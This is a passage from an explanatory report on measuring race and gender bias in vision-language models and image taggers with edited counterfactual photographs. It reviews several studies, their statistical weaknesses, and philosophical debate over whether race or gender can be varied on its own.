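The men average 0.67 and the women −0.83. For the white pair, every answer about the man differs from every answer about the woman, and repeated answers about the same picture never differ. For the Black pair, the man's and woman's answers differ in seven of nine comparisons (78%), but repeated answers about the same picture also differ 67% of the time, so much of the difference between those two pictures could be random.

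Vision-language models vary like this because they usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Three repeats are too few to separate a modest effect from this variation. Even if a model chose "doctor" or "nurse" by coin toss, about one pair in 32 would show a perfect split, with "doctor" all three times for one person and "nurse" all three times for the other. Fraser and Kiritchenko have 40 such pairs of a man and a woman in their job scenes, so they could expect about one perfect split from chance alone. They rightly caution against relying on individual scenes.

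Across all 20 job scenes, the four models gave men significantly higher scores than women. The results for race were weaker. Three models rated white people higher in status than Black people in everyday scenes, and the difference was significant for two. In ten scenes that could suggest a crime, such as a person opening a window, how often the models chose the criminal explanation did not differ significantly by race.

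### Comparing descriptions

Forced choices miss whatever the question leaves out. Fraser and Kiritchenko therefore also asked the models to describe the ten crime-related scenes, write stories about them and list keywords. They then compared the words using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log (word's share of the text about one group / word's share of all the text).

If "criminal" makes up 6 in every 10,000 words about Black men and 2 in every 10,000 words overall, the ratio is 3 and the PMI, which is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, is about 1.6. A word that is equally common for everyone scores 0. PMI can be very high for rare words that happen to appear once or twice, so the researchers looked only at frequent words.

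This revealed differences the forced choice had missed. In a scene with an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models associated the Black man with words about crime or prison. Three did so for the white man and none for the white woman. The researchers found clear bias against Black men or women in three of the ten scenes. In another scene, one model described only the white man in a ski mask as a criminal.

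Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, applied similar methods to the 170,832 pictures from *SocialCounterfactuals*. They collected 57 million responses from five open models and a smaller number from GPT-4o. Since nobody could read them all, they used three automatic methods:

- Word counts: they counted words associated with competence. Pictures of obese and old people drew the fewest.
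- PMI and a judge: they listed the words most associated with each group and asked GPT-4o which could reinforce a stereotype. When people checked its choices, 82% held up.
- Toxicity scores: they used Perspective, a service that estimates how offensive a text is, and subtracted the lowest score in each set of pictures from the highest.

Counts depend on the length of the text, and one model wrote backstories for white women that were three times as long as those for Indian women. A tester who doesn't divide the counts by length may mistake a longer story for a more admiring one.

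The judge's list for Black men includes "hoodie", "shirtless" and "dreadlocks". Those words could come from a prejudiced vision-language model, or from an accurate one describing what Stable Diffusion drew. "Jail", which is also on the list, would be much harder to explain as accurate description than "hoodie". The judge sorted the words without checking them against the pictures. It would be better to have a person or another model look at each picture and mark every word as visible, plausible or invented.

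The toxicity measure can't be negative, so random variation inflates it, as it does a flip rate. It also grows with the number of pictures in a set. If one response in 50 were highly toxic, whatever the picture showed, about 18% of sets of ten pictures would contain such a response, compared with 45% of sets of thirty. The sets that varied race and physique had thirty pictures each, which may partly explain why they nearly always had the largest toxicity gaps. The researchers ran every prompt three times, but they calculated the gap separately for each run and then averaged the gaps, which doesn't remove the inflation.

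How often each group draws the most toxic response is better evidence, because random variation wouldn't favour one group. Black people appear in 2 of the 12 pictures in each race and gender set, or 17%. In the sets with the largest gaps, they drew the most toxic response 40% to 50% of the time. Obese people appear in 20% of the pictures that vary physique and gender, and drew the most toxic response 60% to 80% of the time. Perspective may exaggerate the racial result a little, since it sometimes flagged harmless text that mentioned a Black person and a weapon, such as a police officer's gun.

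Howard, Fraser and colleagues also replaced the picture with a sentence such as "You are looking at a picture of" an obese male doctor, and asked the language model underlying each system the same question. Toxicity followed a similar pattern, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.77. Some of the bias therefore seems to come from the language model rather than from flaws in the pictures.

GPT-4o produced less toxic text than the open models, but it refused to answer for 4% to 6% of the pictures of obese people, about five times its rate for other groups. A tester who excludes refusals would miss this difference.

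### Chief executives and secretaries

In *GenderBias-VL*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the doctor-or-nurse question to 177 occupations. They generated images of people in these occupations with Stable Diffusion XL, changed the people's gender with InstructPix2Pix, and made 34,581 pairs of questions. In each question, the model being tested has to choose between two similar jobs, such as chief executive and executive secretary. The correct answer is the job in the original image prompt.

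They edited pictures in both directions, from men to women and from women to men, which helps to cancel the effects of the editing. Suppose a model gives "chief executive" 10 points more probability when the person is a man, and the editing lowers that probability by 5 points because it blurs the office. Changing a man to a woman then lowers the probability by 15 points, while changing a woman to a man raises it by 5. The average of the drop and the rise is 10 points, which is the true effect of gender. This works only if the damage is equal in both directions, and it wouldn't remove the effect of an editing model that always gives men a tie.

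Across 15 open models, changing the gender moved the probability of the correct job by an average of about 3 percentage points. The effect was much larger for some pairs of jobs, reaching 37 points for dentist and dental hygienist in the worst case. The direction usually matched US employment figures.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models become more biased as they become more capable, and that this is probably inevitable, but their results support a weaker claim. LLaVA-1.5-7B had a bias score of only 1.9 points, but its accuracy changed by 96 points depending on the order of the two options. It was evidently choosing nearly the same letter every time, and a model that ignores the picture can't respond to gender. Among the five models that were over 70% accurate, bias ranged from 4 to 7 points. On the ten most biased pairs of jobs, GPT-4o's notably low bias gave it a better combined score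 for accuracy and bias than the best open model. Gemini-Pro was nearly three times as biased as GPT-4o.

### Newer models and real photographs

The models in these 2024 studies are now several generations old. More recently, in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models. They asked about income and education instead of requesting tags or captions, so their results apply only indirectly to image tagging.

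The researchers chose 48 real photographs of chief executives, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers. They had a Google image model change only the face, to give ten combinations of race and gender for each photograph. Pixels inside the face changed about six times as much as those outside it. The expression differed from the usual one for that photograph in 12% of the versions.

When the models had to choose which of two versions earned more, they usually chose men over women, and they chose white men especially often. In 79% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's match-ups between two groups, one group won more than nine times out of ten. But the models were prompted to imitate how people might judge others, even if the judgements reflected stereotypes. A model that had learned the stereotypes and followed instructions would give the same answers, so this part of the study is poor evidence of how a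 model would describe someone unprompted.

The differences were smaller in the other tasks, which didn't ask for stereotypes. In one, the models picked a salary bracket or a level of education from a single picture. Chen and colleagues report that the models consistently gave men higher salary brackets. But after accounting for the small number of photographs, they could distinguish the average gender gap from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, and the race gap in four.

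They relied more on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of answers differ. It was above zero in all eight cases, but this is weak support because the measure also can't be negative and any random difference raises it. A fair baseline would come from shuffling the race and gender labels among the versions of each photograph and recalculating the divergence many times.

In the most realistic task, the models recommended a salary for a job applicant from a short biography and a portrait. Llama 3.2's recommendations clearly varied with race. For GPT-5, the researchers tested for effects of race, gender and their combination in each of six occupations. One of the 18 results was significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed an effect of race for cooks, nurses and teachers but none overall.

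Chen and colleagues also remade a quarter of the pictures with an OpenAI editor and repeated the multiple-choice questions, a check that earlier studies lacked. They consider the results broadly stable. But in five of their 12 comparisons between the two editors, the gaps had the same direction in only half the cases, as would be expected by chance. Each comparison covered only six occupations, but a tester who used just one editor could still easily have reported the wrong direction.

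A model's stated reason for an answer doesn't establish what caused the answer. When Chen and colleagues asked for a brief reason, 57% of the reasons for salary and 65% of those for education cited the context, such as clothes or surroundings. But the context was almost identical across the ten versions of each photograph, so it can't explain why the answers differed between versions.

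## Whether race or gender can be varied on its own

Some scholars of law and philosophy argue that a person's race or gender can't be changed, even in principle, while everything else about the person stays the same. If they are right, an image editor like the one Chen and colleagues used could not produce ideal counterfactual pairs, even if it left the expression, the clothes and the room unchanged.

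The argument grew out of research on discrimination by police, prosecutors and employers. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, discusses a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy, who is Black, puts on white make-up and goes around New York as "Mr. White". A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper, and a banker lends him $50,000 without collateral or ID. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that a shopkeeper who charged Murphy only when he looked Black would be discriminating, but argues that it is a mistake to think the make-up isolates the effect of race on an otherwise identical man.

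### The argument in steps

Kohler-Hausmann's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An experiment measures the effect of race alone only if it changes a person's race and nothing else that matters.
2. A race is not a physical trait such as skin colour. Slavery, colonisation and segregation attached meanings and consequences to certain traits, and the category consists of those meanings.
3. The meanings affect how people interpret everything else about a person. For example, an employer may value the same high-school diploma differently on a Black applicant's CV, because segregation and neglect left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools.
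4. Changing someone's apparent race therefore changes what their other features mean. Only the bare physical sign could change by itself.
5. The bare sign is not race. An employer who rejected people with freckles would be irrational and unkind, but freckles don't mark anyone's place in society, so this would be a different kind of wrong from racial discrimination.

The experimenter therefore either changes more than one thing or changes something other than race.

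Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to sex. They challenge modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram stands for a separate mechanism that could be changed without affecting the others. A standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of the men who applied were accepted and 35% of the women. This gap arose because more women applied to the competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. The usual diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another path through choice of department. To isolate the direct arrow, the analyst imagines men and women applying to the same departments while the meaning of sex stays the same.

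Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is confused, because the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. They compare sex to Catholicism, where Sunday Mass and the authority of the Pope are part of the religion rather than effects of it. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics started attending Saturday services at a synagogue instead, a researcher could hardly keep measuring the effect of "being Catholic" as if the term still meant the same thing.

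Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, criticize research on biased software for usually treating race as a fixed attribute with a handful of values. They point out that "race" can refer to how a person identifies, the box they tick on a form, the race other people take them to be, the race they think others take them to be, or their physical appearance. These can differ for the same person. Editing the skin in a photograph changes appearance and may change what race viewers perceive, but it can't change how the person identifies.

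These scholars are surely right that race and gender involve more than appearance. But someone testing a tagger alters a picture, not a person, and two image files can be identical except for the pixels that show skin. If a tagger that always returns the same tags for the same file returns different tags for these two, the altered pixels caused the difference, whatever race is. The scholars' objection applies when the tester then calls the altered pixels "race".

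### What a wig changes

A long wig doesn't change a man's gender, but it may change his gender presentation, meaning how masculine or feminine he appears. If he has stubble and wears a suit, most viewers will probably see a man with long hair, but some may take him for a woman if he is clean-shaven and wears a plain jumper.

The tester can ask viewers. Suppose 20 men pose with and without the wig, and the tester records which tags it adds:

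| Viewers' judgement of the man in the wig | Sitters | "Hairstyle" added | "Television presenter" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still a man | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| A woman | 8 | 7 | 4 |

"Hairstyle" appears about equally often in both groups, so longer hair is probably enough to produce it. "Television presenter" appears on four of the 20 sitters, all among the eight men whom viewers took for women. If the tag had landed on four sitters at random, this would have happened only about 1.4% of the time. The tagger may therefore be responding to a feminine appearance. However, those eight men probably had softer features to begin with, and the combination of soft features and long hair may matter for some other reason.

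Putting the same wig on women and men creates a further difficulty. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a man and a woman who apply for jobs with identical CVs and in identical skirts. They differ in more than their sex, because a skirt means something different on a man. If an employer rejects the man, whether that is discrimination depends on which dress codes it is fair to expect, and the experiment can't determine that. Long hair is also less common on men, so it may be more worth mentioning in a man's picture. A tester who expects the tag "hairstyle" equally often for both sexes has made a judgement about fairness and should defend that judgement.

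### What hiring experiments vary

Social scientists who study hiring can't change an applicant's race either, so they change something that conveys it. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar CVs under typically white or Black names, such as Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington. The CVs with white-sounding names got more callbacks.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, offers an account of why this works. Write C for the social category, S for a signal of it, and Y for the outcome:

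C → S → Y.

The experimenter leaves C unchanged and switches S from the value it would normally have for one category to the value it would normally have for the other. Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity raises a painting's price. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original, but could list a genuine painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer.

The method depends on choosing a reliable signal. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth certificates to find names that were much more common in one group, then ran a survey to check that people associated each name with that group. They left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African American but weren't identified that way by respondents.

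An edited portrait works similarly, except that the signal is the face, and human ratings of the edited faces serve the same purpose as the name survey. A survey of people is a good guide to how employers will read a name, because employers are people. But a tagger may respond to details that human raters overlook, or fail to respond to ones they find obvious. A CV is also easier to edit cleanly, because the researcher can change only the name, whereas the signs of gender are spread over the whole face.

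Other discrimination studies use live testers and resemble the matched portraits more closely. Kohler-Hausmann describes one in which Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent people to bargain for new cars. The testers were all between 28 and 32, similarly dressed and, in the researchers' judgement, of average attractiveness. They followed a script and arrived in similar rented cars, but they were still different people, as were the women and men in grey T-shirts.

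Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, but because most people agree that applicants with these qualifications should get the same response, not because the experiments isolate race. There is similar agreement about some tags, such as "doctor", but much less about "hairstyle". Few people would defend a tagger that returned "doctor" for a white man in a white coat and stethoscope but not for a Black woman in the same outfit.

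Weinberger thinks Kohler-Hausmann concedes too little to experiments. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else must step off the pavement to let them pass. Lending a commoner a cape and stick would not explain why Royals have a higher status, but Weinberger points out that it would be a good way to find out whether pedestrians treat commoners and Royals differently. Most tests of taggers are similarly meant to find out whether the tags depend on the visible signs of a group, not to explain where the group's status came from.

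### Which changes belong to the category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite studies in which distinctively Black names led people to make assumptions about social class and criminal records as well as race. If those assumptions are part of how Americans perceive race, an experimenter who chooses names that avoid them removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

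They illustrate the problem with an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. The anthropologist shows people a woman muttering and waving a stick, sometimes in a pointed hat and sometimes in a flat one, and records whether they scream. The pointed hat may change how viewers interpret the whole scene, rather than just adding the belief that she is a witch. They may see someone casting a spell with a wand when she wears the pointed hat, but a woman talking to herself when she wears the flat one. The anthropologist has to decide what viewers are supposed to perceive before choosing the hat.

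Testers face the same choice when they check for entanglement. Suppose an edit meant to make a white person look Black also changes their hair texture. If the tester restores the original hair, the edit becomes a cleaner test of skin colour but a less complete test of apparent race. Earrings are easier to classify as an unwanted side effect, since few people would consider them part of being a Black woman. Lipstick on a face edited to look feminine is harder to classify. Testers can't use statistics to determine what belongs to the category, but they can decide in advance and run both versions when unsure.

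### Race as a bundle

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, agree that race is socially constructed but think this makes experiments easier. If race is made up of many elements, researchers can vary one, such as a name, without varying race as a whole. In later lecture slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025), they call this a partial solution. The element has to be relevant to the question and possible to change, and preferably closely tied to race. Surnames often qualify. According to the slides, about 90% of people named Washington are Black, and 98% of those named Yoder are white.

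This reply fits the IBM experiments that brightened or darkened skin in portraits, since they tested a single, known element of the bundle. But they can't support a conclusion about the whole bundle, because the effect of one element may depend on the others. Suppose a tagger applies "athlete" to 10% of the original portraits, 11% with darker skin, 11% with different hair texture, and 20% with both. Someone who tested each feature separately and added up the effects would expect 12%. The matched sets of eight that Balakrishnan and colleagues generated could reveal this sort of dependence, at least among the three features they varied.

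Kohler-Hausmann's deeper objection is that an element may not keep its usual effect outside the bundle that gave it its meaning. Weinberger adds that calling a name "part of race" doesn't explain why researchers choose names by how well they convey race. Both points count against treating one element as a substitute for race, but a tester can still report how darker skin affected the tags.

The importance of each element also varies from place to place. According to research summarised in Wasow and Sen's slides, skin tone explains more of the economic differences in Haiti than ethnic and racial categories do, while the categories matter more in Guatemala. A test of skin tone may therefore be a better guide to racial bias in some countries than in others.

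### Why Denton and colleagues left out "Male"

Denton and colleagues varied beards, make-up and other visible features, and said that these neither define a social group nor follow from belonging to one. They chose not to make an attribute vector from CelebA's "Male" label.

The label assumes that gender has two values and that anyone can read it from a face. Denton and colleagues argue that reporting results in those terms implicitly endorses sorting people into two opposite categories, which harms people who fit neither. CelebA's celebrities also display a narrow range of gender expression, so the vector would change features that people conventionally read as masculine or feminine. Denton and colleagues worried that publishing the pictures could suggest that women and men do look this way and ought to, even if the paper warned against that reading. They advise researchers to avoid editing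 images along "unstable social constructs like gender" and to keep to observable features.

They did use the label to break down the smile classifier's errors on real photographs. The classifier missed 11.2% of the smiles in pictures labelled "Male" and 5.0% in the rest, and it wrongly reported smiles in 11.9% and 16.5% respectively. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a tester who used no gender label couldn't find such a gap.

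The researchers varied only visible features, so they could report that a beard lowered the smile score without claiming to have changed anyone's gender. But they couldn't directly estimate the effect of making a whole face look more feminine, which Joo and Kärkkäinen measured. They also didn't fully separate the features from gender, since the make-up edit sometimes changed several conventional signs of gender at once. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would probably also dispute the claim that such features don't constitute gender, since conventions about who wears lipstick are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in many societies.

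### Perceived race and gender

Greiner and Rubin (2011) offered another reply in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. They proposed studying the effect of the race or sex that a decision-maker perceives, instead of the person's actual race or sex. Balakrishnan and colleagues took a similar approach when they sorted generated faces by how human raters perceived them.

Observed race, the race that others perceive a person to be, suits tests of image taggers well. Hanna and colleagues list it as an appropriate measure for studying discrimination, and they note that in computer vision it more or less merges with physical appearance, which is all a tagger can use. A generated face has no self-identified race for this measure to miss. With a photograph of a real person, however, testers can report only how a group of viewers saw the edited picture, which may not match how the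 person identifies.

Viewers' judgements of race also depend on the rest of the picture. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite an experiment by Jonathan Freeman and colleagues (2011) in which people were more likely to categorise a person as white in high-status clothing and as Black in low-status clothing. The same edited face might therefore look whiter with a suit than with overalls. A tester who compares occupations should have people rate the whole picture as well as the cropped face, because an edit that changes the perceived race of a mechanic may not change that of a lawyer.

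These replies don't require the tester to decide whether race itself is a cause. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* argues that withholding judgement is reasonable, because race often doesn't meet the conditions for inferring that something is a cause. A tester can accept this and still report the effect of an edit.

### The people the pairs leave out

Katzman and colleagues worry that taggers can reify gender, and a test can too. To make "male" and "female" versions of a face, an image-editing model needs some rule for what distinguishes them, and it usually learns the rule from photographs such as those in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. If a developer then trained a tagger on the pairs to make its tags more consistent, the training data would contain thousands of examples of women who look like female celebrities.

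Pairs of this kind leave out non-binary people. *SocialCounterfactuals* has only two genders, and Balakrishnan and colleagues discarded faces that raters placed near the middle of the gender scale. Joo and Kärkkäinen's slider produces some androgynous faces, but they used these mainly as a baseline for the others. Most of these tests would not detect the problem if a tagger worked well on conventionally masculine and feminine faces but often left out the tag "person" for androgynous ones.

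Adding a "non-binary" version wouldn't solve this, because non-binary people have no single appearance. An image editor would probably invent one, as the editors that Datta and colleagues tested did when asked to make people look gay. It would be better to keep the androgynous faces and report their results separately, without treating the faces as pictures of non-binary people. Testing how a tagger treats non-binary or transgender people requires photographs of them, preferably with their consent and their own descriptions of their gender. Scheuerman's finding about the misclassification of trans men came from a similar audit, and edited "male" and "female" faces could not have produced it.

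Racial categories raise similar problems. Hanna and colleagues note that the US census relied on interviewers to identify people's race until 1960, when it began asking people to identify their own. They also cite a sociologist who studies imprisonment in Wisconsin and reports that one person's recorded race can change between records in the same jurisdiction. They ask researchers to explain which racial categories they chose, who assigned people to them and how, but not to stop using the categories, because race affects people's lives even though societies invented it.

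Hanna and colleagues welcome the move towards using skin tone instead of race in tests of computer vision, but they warn that sorting people by the proportions of their faces recalls physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from appearance. They also ask researchers not to equate physical features with race. A tester who has only darkened the skin in a set of portraits should therefore label the edited portraits "darker skin" rather than "Black".

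## What a changed or unchanged tag shows

Suppose a tester darkens the skin in a portrait and the tag "doctor" disappears. If the tagger always returns the same tags for the same file, the altered pixels caused the change on that portrait. The tester needs other evidence to say how often the effect occurs in everyday use, what harm it does, or whether the tagger was wrong to drop the tag. An unchanged tag shows even less, because a tagger can return identical tags for every edited pair and still tag women and men very differently across ordinary photographs.

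### From test pairs to ordinary photographs

A flip rate is an average over the pictures the tester chose. Suppose "doctor" flips on 20% of the pairs that include a white coat and on 1% of the rest. If half the test pairs include a white coat, the flip rate is 10.5%. In a family's photo library, where perhaps 2% of the pictures include one, it would be about 1.4%. Both figures are correct, but a tester can't calculate the second without knowing what people's photographs contain.

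Jung and colleagues' edited photographs show how large the difference can be. They chose equal numbers of women and men with and without blond hair from CelebA, although most of the blond people in that collection are women. Their ordinary classifier for blond hair was right on 95.5% of CelebA's test photographs but only 77.2% of the edited versions. Flaws in the editing may explain part of the drop. But turning blond women into men also produces many blond men, who were rare in the classifier's training data.

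In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) study a system that describes pictures in a sentence. They similarly warn that test results can't show how the system would describe a situation if the test collection has no pictures of it.

### One missing tag, two kinds of harm

The method alone doesn't show which harm a test measures, and the tag may not either. If adding an assistive device to a picture removes the tag "person", Katzman and colleagues call the harm erasing. If a tagger applies "human" more accurately to white people than to others, they call it demeaning. Wang and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on Katzman's paper, classify a failure to mention people as demeaning because it dehumanises them. Someone who reports that "person" disappeared could therefore defend calling the harm either erasing or demeaning.

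The "gun" tag on the hand-held thermometer is another example. Wang and colleagues classify wrongly mentioning a weapon in a picture of a Black person as demeaning, and note that it is also a stereotype.

A single flipped pair is thin evidence of harm to a whole group's standing, unless the tag is as offensive as "gorillas".

### When the tags should differ

Wang and colleagues tested their captioning system on 17,360 photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have labelled the objects. After adjusting for the size and position of the common objects in each picture, they found 23 types of object that the captions correctly mentioned more often for one gender.

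The captions mentioned ties less often when the main person was a woman. In the published examples, the system left out a tie worn by a woman in the foreground but mentioned one worn by a man, which looks like a stereotype. The captions also mentioned dresses less often when the main person was a man, but in those examples someone in the background was wearing the dress, and the researchers think the system may have been right to leave it out. Both differences were statistically significant, and the researchers had to look at the pictures to tell the apparent stereotype from the possibly reasonable omission.

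Identical tags are sometimes the wrong result. Suppose an editor turns the marching suffragists from Katzman's example into men. A tagger that returns "people", "walking" and "street" for both versions passes an invariance test, while one that recognises a women's suffrage march in the original fails. Katzman and colleagues raise a similar concern about pictures of Black and white football players. Making the tags equally common for both groups is a simple way to prevent stereotyping, but it can also deny that race has affected the players' lives.

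The same word can also do more harm to one group than to another. A tagger that returned "boy" for a young man regardless of his skin colour would pass the test, but "boy" has a long history as an insult to Black men. Wang and colleagues therefore directly searched the captions for this use instead of comparing groups.

Besides the tags that must not change, the tester therefore needs to list tags that should change with the edit and tags that would be unacceptable on one version of the image even if the tagger gave them to both.

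### Passing without being fair

A tagger that returns only "person" for every picture would pass any invariance test, because its flip rate is zero, but it would be useless. Google's Cloud Vision is a partial example because it now returns "person" instead of "man" or "woman", so those two tags can't flip. A limited vocabulary can also hide a harm. Katzman and colleagues give the example of a tagger that has a tag for the Bible but none for the Quran or the Torah. Swapping the people in the picture wouldn't reveal that omission.

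Testers can guard against empty passes by reporting accuracy along with the flip rate. When Jung and colleagues compared training methods, they considered only classifiers that were at least 98% as accurate as the ordinary one on a separate set of photographs.

Even an accurate tagger can pass because the edit left the relevant clues in place. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, measured how many such clues there are. They hid parts of the photographs in COCO and trained classifiers to predict from what remained whether the person was labelled female or male. The table gives each classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random picture of a woman as more likely to be female than a random picture of a man. Guessing would score 50%.

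| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4% |
| The background, with the person's exact outline blanked out | 79.6% |
| Only a list of the objects present | 75.4% |
| The background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| Only the size and position of that rectangle | 58.0% |
| Only the average amounts of red, green and blue | 58.0% |

The average colour carries some information because many of the men were on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appeared close up. Skateboards and ties were among the best predictors of a man, and hair driers and handbags among the best predictors of a woman. On a second collection, OpenImages, the classifiers scored about 63% when a rectangle covered the person and 59% from the average colour.

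An editor that alters only a face doesn't change these clues. If a tagger has learned to apply "secretary" to people with handbags, making the face more masculine won't remove the tag, but women will still get it more often across the collection.

Meister and colleagues caution that finding a clue doesn't prove that any particular system uses it, or that using it does harm. Removing every clue isn't realistic. They examined a method meant to hide a person's gender by deleting the most revealing pixels, and found that 77% of the deleted pixels were in the background. The method blanked out about a fifth of the background on average, including parts that a tagger might need.

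### A tag that depends on hair

An invariance test can miss a large gap between women and men. Suppose a tagger applies "television presenter" to 80% of people with long hair and 20% of people with short hair, regardless of their faces. In the collection, 75% of the women and 15% of the men have long hair. If the tester edits each face to look like the other gender but doesn't change the hair, the tags stay the same, even though the tagger applies "television presenter" to 65% of the women and 29% of the men.

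No tag flips. But the share of each group that gets the tag is

- women: 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65%
- men: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 29%.

The gap of 36 percentage points is the effect of hair on the tag (60 points) multiplied by the difference in how common long hair is (also 60 points). It would disappear if the tagger ignored hair, or if women and men in the collection had long hair equally often.

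A wig test would reveal this dependence, since adding long hair would raise the tag's frequency by 60 points. The face edit correctly shows that the tagger does not respond to faces, but the tester would be wrong to conclude that the tagger treats women and men alike.

Whether the gap is unfair depends on the tag. If the tag were "long hair", a gap between the groups would be accurate. But women get the tag "television presenter" more than twice as often because of how they wear their hair.

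### Jung's edited photographs

Jung and colleagues tested whether real classifiers can be invariant to a person's apparent sex and still have a large group gap. Each classifier gave a yes-or-no answer, like a tagger with a single tag. One detected blond hair in photographs from CelebA, and the other detected smiles in photographs from LFW, another collection of faces.

They made the counterfactual pairs with InstructPix2Pix, using the instructions "turn the woman into a man" and "turn the man into a woman". This gave 720 pairs from CelebA and 632 from LFW. Five people then judged whether each edit was correct, with guidelines that covered nine sex-related features:

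- facial hair, the hairline and the texture of the skin
- the jawline, chin, brow ridge and cheekbones
- the lips and the Adam's apple.

The researchers added make-up to the guidelines because InstructPix2Pix tended to remove it when making women look like men, and they didn't want to reject every pair where this happened. They kept a pair if at least three of the five people approved it, which left only 230 of the CelebA pairs and 144 of the LFW pairs.

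In CelebA, the raters rejected 57% of the edits that started with a woman and 80% of those that started with a man. Because the original set was balanced, about two-thirds of the remaining pairs must start with a photograph of a woman.

Five other people checked the surviving pairs. By majority vote, the person's apparent sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. Blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in an average of 96.0% of the CelebA pairs and 93.8% of the LFW pairs. These rates are high, but some flips may still be correct, because a smile classifier should change its output if the edit removes a smile.

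### How large the group gap can be

The researchers measured the group gap with equalised odds, which requires a classifier to tag women and men at the same rate when the true answer is the same. For example, it should tag the same share of blond women and blond men as blond. If it tags 90% of the blond women and 43% of the blond men, the gap is 47 percentage points. The researchers made the same comparison for people who aren't blond and reported the larger gap.

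They explain the relationship between invariance and this gap with a causal diagram. Write Y for the true label (blond or not), A for sex and G for some other feature, such as hair length. Each affects its own part of the picture:

Y → X_Y, A → X_A, G → X_G.

The three parts make up the photograph. The diagram treats sex and hair length as only correlated, so changing A alters X_A, the visible signs of sex, but not X_G.

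For a classifier that is perfectly invariant to A, their Theorem 4.1 limits the gap. For any true label y and any prediction y′,

|P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y)| ≤ sum over X_Y of P(X_Y | Y = y) × D(X_Y),

where D(X_Y) is the largest change in the probability of prediction y′ that altering X_G alone could produce. The reasoning is as follows:

1. Compare women and men who have the same true label, such as blond women and blond men.
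2. The classifier is invariant to sex, so X_A can't affect its answers.
3. In the diagram, X_Y depends only on the true label, so blond hair looks the same in both groups.
4. Only X_G is distributed differently, so the groups' average results can't differ by more than the largest effect that X_G can have.

In the "television presenter" example, the theorem allows a gap of up to 60 points if the percentages also hold among people with the same true label. The actual gap is 36 points. The theorem sets an upper limit on the gap but doesn't imply that one exists. A classifier could depend heavily on hair and still have no gap if women and men wore their hair alike.

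The diagram does not fit CelebA exactly. Jung and colleagues assume that no path connects sex to the true label, but sex and blond hair are strongly correlated in these photographs. The proof still seems to hold, because it requires only the weaker assumption in step 3.

### Fewer flips, but no smaller gap

The researchers then trained classifiers to be invariant. The simplest method was to add edited photographs to the training set. A stronger one, called counterfactual pairing, also penalises the classifier whenever it represents a photograph and its edited version differently inside the network. The table shows average percentages over four training runs:

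| Training method | CelebA accuracy | CelebA flip rate | CelebA equalised-odds gap | LFW flip rate | LFW equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Edited photographs added | 95.41 | 4.65 | 44.71 | 12.15 | 7.86 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 | 9.20 | 8.74 |

Counterfactual pairing reduced the flips on CelebA from about 24 of the 230 pairs to about 6. The equalised-odds gap rose by about 4 points, but this could be chance, because the results of the four ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 5.57 points. The results show more firmly that a classifier can become almost invariant on the edited pairs and still have a gap of around 50 points on ordinary photographs.

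The low flip rate may also somewhat understate how much the classifier responds to a person's sex. The researchers used InstructPix2Pix, with the same instructions, to make both the training pairs and the test pairs. The classifier may have learned to ignore that program's typical changes while remaining more sensitive to other signs of a person's sex. Testing it on pairs made with a different editing program would help settle this.

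To test whether hair length caused the gap, the researchers used another editing program to lengthen or shorten the hair in 160 CelebA photographs. The ordinary classifier changed its answer on 15.3% of them, and the one trained with counterfactual pairing on 20.4%. Jung and colleagues suggest that a network prevented from using one easy clue to guess who is blond, such as the visible signs of sex, relies more on another, such as long hair. Some of these changes may be reasonable, though, because cutting hair short leaves less of its colour visible.

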